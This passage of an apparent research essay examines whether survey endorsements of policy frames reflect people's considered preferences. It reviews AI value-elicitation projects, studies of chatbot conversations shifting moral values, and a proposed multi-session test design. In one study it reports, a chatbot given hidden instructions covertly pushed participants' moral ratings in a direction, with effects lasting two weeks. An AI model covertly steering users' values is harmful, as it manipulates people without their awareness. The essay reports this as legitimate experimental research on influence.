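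The two surveys also used different kinds of answers. Ratings of 4.4 and 4.6 out of five leave little room for one list to stand out, while a choice between two lists can produce a lopsided result even when most people have only a slight preference. The 41 to 10 result is good evidence of which of these lists people would pick, but weaker evidence of how strongly they hold the principles on it or what they would have picked if there had been a third.

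| Project | What respondents saw | What they were asked | Did they see one policy in several frames? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Graph Elicitation | Two values cards and a story about moving from one to the other | Whether the person in the story became wiser | No, though the cards stressed different considerations |
| OpenAI's Model Spec consultation | Four replies to the same prompt | Which replies they preferred, and why | No |
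| Grounded Constitutional AI | Two lists of different principles, or single principles | Which list they preferred, or how far they agreed with a principle | No |

None of these projects set out to test frame endorsement, and a company can't cite them as evidence that people reflectively endorse one description of a policy over another. Bell and colleagues call their constitutions candidates that developers should check with the people affected before using them.

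### What a conversation can do to an answer

In Moral Graph Elicitation, participants talked with a chatbot about their values shortly before voting on the stories. Two experiments from 2026 are relevant to whether such a conversation could change what people endorse afterward.

For *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai recruited 200 American adults to read three real dilemmas posted online. One was about whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner would rather stay. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed summary written by AI. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any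 value.

The conversations nevertheless moved people towards what the researchers call personal focus, giving more weight to values like achievement and independence relative to tradition, security and concern for others. The shift was similar for all three chatbots, at 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) compared with the group that read the summary. Participants' own success became more important to them, but they didn't report caring much less about others. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference had almost disappeared.

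Rahman and colleagues warn that when a researcher uses a language model to ask people about their values, the answers may partly reflect whatever the conversation has just brought to mind. They suggest also measuring values beforehand, by some other method, or after a delay. The warning applies fairly directly to Moral Graph Elicitation, where participants completed the interview and the vote within 15 minutes. But its interviewer asked about values openly, so the size and direction of any shift could be quite different.

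People in the experiment who chatted spent a few minutes longer on the task than those who read the summary, so some of the shift may come from extra time to think. And because the third dilemma was new, the return to normal shows that people's general priorities recovered, but not that they would have taken back their advice about the second dilemma.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to try to change people's moral judgments. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After rating each act, they talked with the chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to shift the rating, down if it was above 5 and up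 if it was below. For the other four, they discussed a harmless topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

The table gives the average ratings of the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions, on different acts, and who completed the follow-up two weeks later.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgement | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
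| Argued for a more lenient judgement | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Talked about something else | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues reported immediate changes of 0.74 and 1.58 standard deviations. The later changes were 1.04 and just over 2 (2.07 in the abstract, 2.27 in the results). They found a similar lasting fall when they analysed the lenient conversations for all 47 people who completed the follow-up.

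These numbers probably make the effect look bigger than it was. When Teng and colleagues compared the persuasive conversations with the harmless ones, the difference in how far people moved in the intended direction was only 0.18 standard deviations at first and 0.41 after two weeks. The chatbot also always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out as the explanation. However, comparison with a conversation about cats doesn't show how five minutes of neutral discussion about the manager would have changed people's ratings. The study is good evidence that such changes can last but weaker evidence of their size.

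Participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the harmless one and found it no more convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of its influence, but some may have noticed that it was arguing with them and found its arguments weak. In the other experiment, too, people's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far their values shifted. Researchers therefore can't rule out influence by asking participants whether they liked or trusted the process, which is much of what participants in Moral Graph Elicitation were asked at the end.

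### Why an endorsement that lasts may still not be the person's own

If an endorsement fades within an hour, there is good reason to doubt that it expressed a settled view. But an endorsement is not trustworthy just because it lasts. In Teng and colleagues' results, judgements that a chatbot had been told to produce were still there after two weeks.

The more often endorsements produced by slanted conversations fade, the stronger the evidence that a lasting endorsement is the respondent's own. Suppose a researcher thinks an endorsement is equally likely to be the respondent's own or the product of a slanted conversation, and that 90% of people's own endorsements last two weeks. If only 20% of those produced by slanted conversations last that long, an endorsement that survives has an 82% chance of being the respondent's own, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82. If 80% of them last, the chance is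 only 53%, barely above the initial 50%.

This calculation wrongly assumes that a view prompted by a chatbot cannot be her own. Suppose a chatbot tells our respondent that a common medicine is dangerous at a much lower dose than she had thought, and she comes to favour withholding the information. If the claim is true and she would stand by her reasoning, the view is hers, even though she would not hold it without the chatbot. Another chatbot might lead her to the same view by telling a frightening story about a teenager and leaving out the carer. She might keep the view for years in either case, so to tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to know what changed her mind and whether an equally well-told account could have changed it the other way.

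### The designers' reply

Designers of these consultations can accept most of this and reply that deliberation is meant to change people. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values improve over time as people notice things they had missed, and that averaging everyone's present opinions would cut this learning short. They compare their stories to deliberative democracy, in which citizens hear one another's reasons before they vote. About 70% of their participants said they had learned something about other people's values. On this view, someone who answers differently after a good interview has learned from it.

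In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) offer some support. They start from Slovic's idea that people construct preferences when asked, and conclude that researchers should help them do it well. Of their 30 participants, 21 explained what counts as respectful behaviour in a simulated orchard and nine judged dilemmas about self-driving cars. A language model suggested which features each person seemed to rely on, proposed others they might consider, and prompted them to explain why these did or didn't matter. Participants then judged 50 further cases. A system with access to these discussions predicted their judgements 9% to 12% more accurately than one built without the reflective dialogue.

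So the dialogue captured something that carried over to new cases. But participants judged those cases in the same session, so the dialogue may have shaped the judgements it helped to predict. Unlike the wisdom stories, Blair and colleagues' method does invite people to reject what the model suggests.

The designers can add that their influence is open to inspection. The Meaning Alignment Institute published its graph and data, and anyone can read the prompts that produced the stories. An outside group could check how chats became cards and trace a winning value back to what individual participants said. By contrast, people persuaded by an advertisement can seldom see the instructions its writers were given.

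This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks that influence alone disqualifies an endorsement, since a bare choice between two labels also influences people, and gives them no reasons. But the reply depends on separating learning from manipulation. Edelman and colleagues distinguish a change that someone would endorse on further reflection from a drift caused by outside pressure. An audit trail lets other people look for this difference but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

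The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that a superintelligent AI could one day add to the moral graph while humans check its reasoning. It says this requires reasoning that is "hard to counterfeit", so that an AI can't make just any change of values sound good. The same condition applies to the stories that GPT-4 wrote for the 500 Americans. If GPT-4 could have made giving up curiosity for discipline sound as wise as giving up discipline for curiosity, their votes are better evidence of its storytelling than of the merits of either value.

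## How to test whether an endorsement is stable and second-order

Showing some readers the wisdom stories in reverse would have helped to separate the merits of the values from GPT-4's storytelling. A researcher can similarly test whether a frame endorsement is stable by changing things that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the endorsement changes. A stable endorsement may still not be second-order, and checking that requires different tests.

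### The design

The chatbot study would need three sessions.

1. Each respondent chooses between withholding the medical information and providing it under one frame, answers some unrelated questions, then chooses again under the other frame. A coin toss decides which frame comes first. A small random group reads the same frame both times.
2. About a week later, she sees both frames together, and a new coin toss decides which comes first. The computer also picks her endorsement prompt at random. It may be "Which of your two answers should decide the policy?", "Which of your two answers do you want us to count?" or a reversed version, "Which of your two answers should we set aside?" A random half of the sample can also answer "both" or "I can't rank them".
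3. A few weeks after that, she answers the same prompt again. Most respondents now see the frames in the opposite order, and the rest see them in the same order as before.

Running the first two steps in separate sessions lets the researcher identify the frame-dependent respondents before tossing the second coin. A single sitting would be cheaper, but people sometimes anchor on the first frame they read, so the order could affect who gives two different answers. The frame-dependent respondents who saw "protecting users" first might then differ systematically from those who saw it second.

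Asking people to choose under both frames probably distorts the framing effect only slightly. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six well-known political experiments on 13,163 American adults, measuring some people's opinions once and others' twice. Measuring twice made the average effects a little smaller and the estimates much more precise, even when the two questions were close together.

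Researchers should randomize the order and the prompt separately so that every prompt appears equally often with every order. The reversed prompt, which asks people which answer to set aside, tests for a difference between choosing and rejecting, which *Framing the Default* treats as a framing effect in its own right. If 60% of one group say their "protecting users" answer should decide the policy, about 40% of a similar group should say it is the one to set aside. If 50% say to set it aside, at least a tenth of respondents would both choose and reject the same answer if asked both questions.

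The prompt should also avoid teaching people what to say. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), the two main ways of finding out whether people regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes both involve some "education" or "preaching". Even the question "Which of your two answers should decide the policy?" implies that one of them should, so half of the sample is given the option not to choose.

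### Why frame-dependent respondents are the informative group

An endorsement can change the recorded policy only for a frame-dependent respondent, so these are the people whose endorsements need testing.

Analysing all respondents together can hide an order effect among those who are frame-dependent. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people which description they stand behind. The 300 who are frame-dependent endorse "protecting users" 18 percentage points more often when it comes first, while the other 700 pick whichever description suits the policy they already favour, regardless of order. Across the whole sample, the gap is 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 points. With 500 people seeing each order, the 95% interval would run from about −1 to 12 points, so the researcher might report no significant order effect despite the 18-point gap among the 300 people whose endorsements matter.

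### The same data with two explanations

As before, P is the frame "protecting users" and R is "restricting what adults may know". In the second session, 150 of those 300 people see P first, and 93 (62%) endorse it. The other 150 see P second, and 66 (44%) endorse P.

The standard error of the 18-point gap, which measures how much it would vary between samples, is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 150 + 0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 points. The 95% interval is about 7 to 29 points. Order very probably matters, but these figures don't show how many people it affects.

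To see why, divide the 300 into four types. Let *p* be the share who endorse P in either order, *r* the share who endorse R in either order, *f* the share who endorse whichever frame comes first, and *l* the share who endorse whichever comes last. When P comes first, it gets the support of *p* and *f*. When P comes last, it gets the support of *p* and *l*. So:

- *p* + *f* = 62%
- *p* + *l* = 44%
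- *p* + *r* + *f* + *l* = 100%

There are four unknowns and only three equations, so more than one set of values fits the data exactly, and the researcher has to make an assumption to choose between them. If nobody favours the last frame, *l* is 0, *p* is 44%, *f* is 62 − 44 = 18%, and the remaining 38% stably endorse R. If 10% favour the last frame, *p* is 44 − 10 = 34%, *f* is 62 − 34 = 28%, and *r* is 100 − 34 − 28 − 10 = 28%.

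More extreme sets fit too. Each extra point of *l* lowers *p* and *r* by one point each, until *l* reaches 38% and nobody stably endorses R. The share of people with a stable endorsement could be anywhere from 6% to 82%. A larger sample would not settle this, because it would not supply the missing equation.

Asking the same people in both orders provides the missing information. The table shows how the 300 people would answer if they all returned and none remembered the earlier session.

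| Endorsed when P came first | Endorsed when R came first | Type | If nobody favours the last frame | If 10% favour the last frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | Stably endorses P | 132 | 102 |
| R | R | Stably endorses R | 114 | 84 |
| P | R | Follows the first frame | 54 | 84 |
| R | P | Follows the last frame | 0 | 30 |

In both columns, 186 people (62%) endorse P when it comes first and 132 (44%) when it comes second. The columns differ only in how individual people's two answers pair up.

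### What if people remember?

People may remember what they endorsed a few weeks ago and repeat it. If everyone did this, all 300 would look stable, whatever produced their first endorsement.

The third session would reveal this. With the order reversed, people who originally saw P first would still endorse it 62% of the time, and those who originally saw it second would still endorse it 44% of the time. The 18-point gap would now favour the last frame instead of the first, so a researcher who averaged the two sessions would find no order effect.

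Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out the general rule for experiments in which everyone gets both treatments in random order. Averaging the two periods gives the true effect plus half of the carryover gap, which is the difference in average carryover between the two sequences. If carryover is equal in both sequences, the average equals the true effect. In the example, the true effect is 18 points and the carryover gap is −36, so the average is zero.

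Liu and Zhang show that averaging the sessions is unsafe even when a test for carryover finds nothing significant. They took an experiment in which support for government spending was about 0.28 points lower, on a three-point scale, when the question said "welfare" than when it said "assistance to the poor". They then subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of people who had read "welfare" first. The test missed this artificial carryover, although it would bias the average by 0.10 points. Researchers should explain why they expect any carryover gap to be small, and report how large it would have to be to overturn their conclusion. For endorsements, the safest estimate of the order effect comes from the second session alone, when respondents see the frames together for the first time. The third session is for sorting people into types, and the sorting is less reliable the more they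 remember of the earlier sessions.

### What stable people can tell us about the rest

Goldin and Reck use much the same logic when they infer preferences from people whose choices don't vary with the frame. They assume that a frame moves people in only one direction, which they call frame monotonicity, and they call people who break this assumption frame-defiers. In the endorsement example, the order of the frames is the influence on people's choices, and people who favour the last frame are the defiers.

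If there are no defiers, who here are people who favour the last frame, Goldin and Reck's formula gives the share of stable respondents who endorse P as 44 ÷ (44 + 38), or 54%. If 10% of respondents are defiers, the true share is 34 ÷ (34 + 28), or 55%. Goldin and Reck prove that ignoring defiers always moves the estimate towards 50%, so 54% is a minimum. But this majority is well within sampling error. In both cases, people who stably endorse P outnumber those who stably endorse R by six points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 17.

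To extend the result to people whose endorsement depends on the order of the frames, a researcher must assume what Goldin and Reck call consistency independence. Here, that means the stability of a person's endorsement is unrelated to which frame she would endorse if order didn't sway her. This could easily be false, since nurses, for example, may have more stable views about doses than other people and also be more eager to provide them.

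Goldin and Reck's pension data show how much depends on assuming that people whose choice changes with the default have the same preferences as people whose choice doesn't. At a large American company, 49% of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, and 86% joined when the company enrolled them automatically. If automatic enrollment stopped no one from joining who would otherwise have signed up (frame monotonicity), 63% of employees are consistent, meaning they would make the same choice either way, and 78% of these prefer to join. But groups with a larger share of consistent employees also had a larger share who wanted to join, so the inconsistent employees probably had different preferences. When Goldin and Reck assumed that consistent and inconsistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay have the same preferences, they estimated that 71% of the inconsistent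 employees wanted to join. Their estimate was 56% under another model, in which people stick with the default when they have little to gain from changing it.

Goldin and Reck also suggest randomly giving some people conditions that make them more consistent, such as more time, and then working out what the newly consistent people prefer. In their hypothetical example about online privacy, 53% of people who were consistent without the extra help would share their data, compared with 25% of those who became consistent with it. The method works only if the help doesn't change what people want. More time to read the two frames might meet that requirement, but a moving page about the carer would not, because it could change which frame a respondent endorses as well as how firmly she endorses it.

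Goldin and Reck's method of estimating everyone's preferences assumes that an employee who follows the default still has a preference about pensions, but a respondent who endorses whichever frame comes first may have no second-order preference at all. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that some people think inconsistent choices reflect no preference, in which case the analysis should cover only people who choose consistently. For endorsements, it seems better to limit the analysis in this way unless there is independent evidence that the other respondents have a view.

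### How much do answers change without a new frame?

Another weakness of the table of types is that people also change their answers for no obvious reason. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by repeatedly asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in factors such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered at least 300 questions each over up to ten sessions in two weeks, and six pairs of patients kept reappearing.

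When one patient had an obviously stronger claim, people made their usual choice over 99% of the time on average. On the three controversial pairs, they did so only 86% to 88% of the time. The computer asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so accidental responses don't explain the inconsistency. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. Choices were least stable when the two patients seemed about equally deserving by the person's own standards.

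Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on the harder cases. The figures for the public may be higher, because the sample excludes 823 people who passed the attention checks but didn't complete enough sessions, and people who keep coming back are probably more careful than most.

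These percentages understate how often a retest would show a change. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, any two of her answers have about a 24% chance of differing (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24). The average across Boerstler and colleagues' respondents would be closer to 20%, because some people hardly ever change their answers.

If endorsements are that unsteady, unsteadiness alone would make about 10% of respondents appear to follow the first frame and another 10% the last. The 30 people in the bottom right of the table might therefore not be following any frame. But unsteadiness can't easily explain the 18-point gap, because it should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other.

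Inconsistent answers also affect who counts as frame-dependent. If a fifth of people would give two different answers to the same description, up to 200 of the 300 people counted as frame-dependent may not be responding to the frames. The kidney figures are only a rough guide to a question about chatbots, so the design includes its own baselines. The group that reads the same frame twice in the first session shows how much policy answers change when the frame doesn't. The group that sees the same order again in the third session shows how much endorsements change when the order doesn't. If 38% of people change their endorsement when the order is reversed and 20% change it when the order stays the same, the new order accounts for about 18 percentage points.

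Even the kidney questions varied slightly, because the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to stop people from recognising the questions. Some of the apparent noise may therefore be an effect of layout.

Not every change in what people endorse is noise. Keswani and colleagues found that some people relied more and more on the feature they cared about most. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and a researcher can't tell which from the choices alone. Researchers should therefore ask people who change their endorsement whether they have since learned or thought of something. People don't always know their own reasons, but "my mother was in hospital last week" gives a possible reason for the change, while "I don't remember what I said" does not.

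### Why stability is not enough

An endorsement can be stable because it has become a habit. TU Dresden (2026) describes a study of 15 datasets from more than 700 people, which found that people tend to repeat choices they once preferred in a particular context, and may do so even when an equally good or better option is available. A respondent who clicked "protecting users" once may keep clicking it out of habit.

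A person may also have a steady opinion about which wording fits. In *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, people had to choose between "half full" and "half empty". When the comparison level was low, 40% chose "half full", compared with 21% when it was high.

**Does the endorsement differ from approval of the favoured policy?** Treiman and Kool (2024), in *Choosing the right frame*, let people choose whether a safe and a risky option were described as gains or losses before choosing between them. Most preferred the gain frame, especially people who disliked risk, and they would give something up to get the frame they wanted. They may have picked the description that suited a choice they were already going to make, or they may have used the frame to help themselves choose as they wanted to. The second is much closer to a second-order preference.

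One way to separate these possibilities is to give our respondent evidence that her frame supports the opposite policy. For example, the researcher could tell her that people who can't find out a maximum dose from the chatbot tend to guess, and that more of them are poisoned as a result. If she wants her concern for users' safety to decide the matter, she should keep endorsing "protecting users" but now favor providing the information. If she liked the frame only because it supported withholding the information, she has a reason to drop it. She might also doubt the new evidence, so the researcher should ask whether she believes it.

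Another test holds the outcome fixed. Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, gives the example of a wife who doesn't want to tell her husband to do the dishes, because he should want to do them. In Ji's theory, a choice has value both for its outcome and for what it reveals about the chooser's preferences. A researcher could tell the respondent that the company has already decided to withhold the information, then ask whether she still cares which of her two answers goes on record. If she doesn't, she probably cared about the policy and not about which of her preferences should count. Even if she does care, she may just want to look responsible.

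On Watson's view, a person's endorsement of a frame may reflect careful thought even if it always matches the policy she prefers. But if the two always match, the company could drop the endorsement question and ask only which policy she favours after reading both frames.

**Does it guide choices on new questions?** If someone wants her preference for protecting users to count, it should influence her answers to new questions, such as one about a chatbot that explains how to fast for a week. The new questions shouldn't repeat the phrase "protecting users", because she could answer by recognising it. The protective answer should be "yes" to some questions and "no" to others, so that always clicking the same button doesn't look like applying a principle.

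A study by Nielsen and Rehbeck gives reason to expect disappointing results. People who wanted a rule to choose between lotteries for them broke that rule about as often as people who preferred to choose for themselves. Their endorsement may have been sincere, but it did not make them better at following the rule without a reminder.

The researcher also needs to check whether people who endorsed "protecting users" choose differently from people who endorsed the other frame but were equally keen on withholding the dose. Predicting each respondent's choices accurately isn't enough, because different people often choose alike. When Boerstler and colleagues built statistical models of people's choices about who should receive a kidney, two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on about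 73%. A researcher who correctly predicted 80% of a respondent's new choices would therefore have learned little about her in particular.

**Does the person keep her endorsed answer when its result is unwelcome?** Before seeing any new cases, the respondent could agree to let her endorsed answer decide them, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants let a rule choose for them. The researcher then shows her a case where the answer goes against her, such as a rule that hides the maximum dose of her own medicine, and lets her withdraw. The disadvantage has to come from the answer itself. Treiman and Kool's participants were willing to pay for a frame, so paying for one doesn't show that a person accepts its consequences.

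People who keep their endorsement when it becomes inconvenient may just be stubborn. To check, the researcher can give another group a good reason to change their minds. Someone who accepts an inconvenience but responds to relevant evidence seems much more likely to hold a considered view than someone who never changes their mind. If someone withdraws their endorsement because of the inconvenience, the researcher should ask whether they still think the rule is right, since they may be like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on.

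### What would count against each position

We would have good reason to doubt that endorsements show reflective preferences if reversing the order of the versions changed many more endorsements than asking again in the same order did. If 50% changed after a reversal and 20% without one, a company could hardly treat the typical endorsement as a considered judgement. We would also have reason for doubt if endorsements were stable but didn't help predict new choices once we knew which policy the respondent preferred. They might still be sincere, but we would have no evidence that they reflected a preference about preferences.

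The view that endorsement is another context effect would be harder to defend if reversing the order changed no more endorsements than an ordinary retest, and changes in each direction were equally common. Finding no difference between the two groups wouldn't be enough, because opposite order effects can cancel out. The endorsements would also have to survive the reversed prompt and pass the tests on new questions and unwelcome answers. A defender could always reply that the researcher had tried too few contexts, but that reply gets weaker each time a new display fails to change the answers.

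Bermúdez's position predicts that many frame-dependent people will answer "both" when they can. If only 10 of 150 did so, and most of the others gave stable endorsements that passed the three tests, few people's answers would need his account to explain them. It would also count against him if most people who answered "both" then ranked the two policies the same way whichever frame they read, because that would be ordinary deliberation. The results would support his position more if these people gave opposite rankings under the two frames, knew it, and still stood by both rankings a month later.
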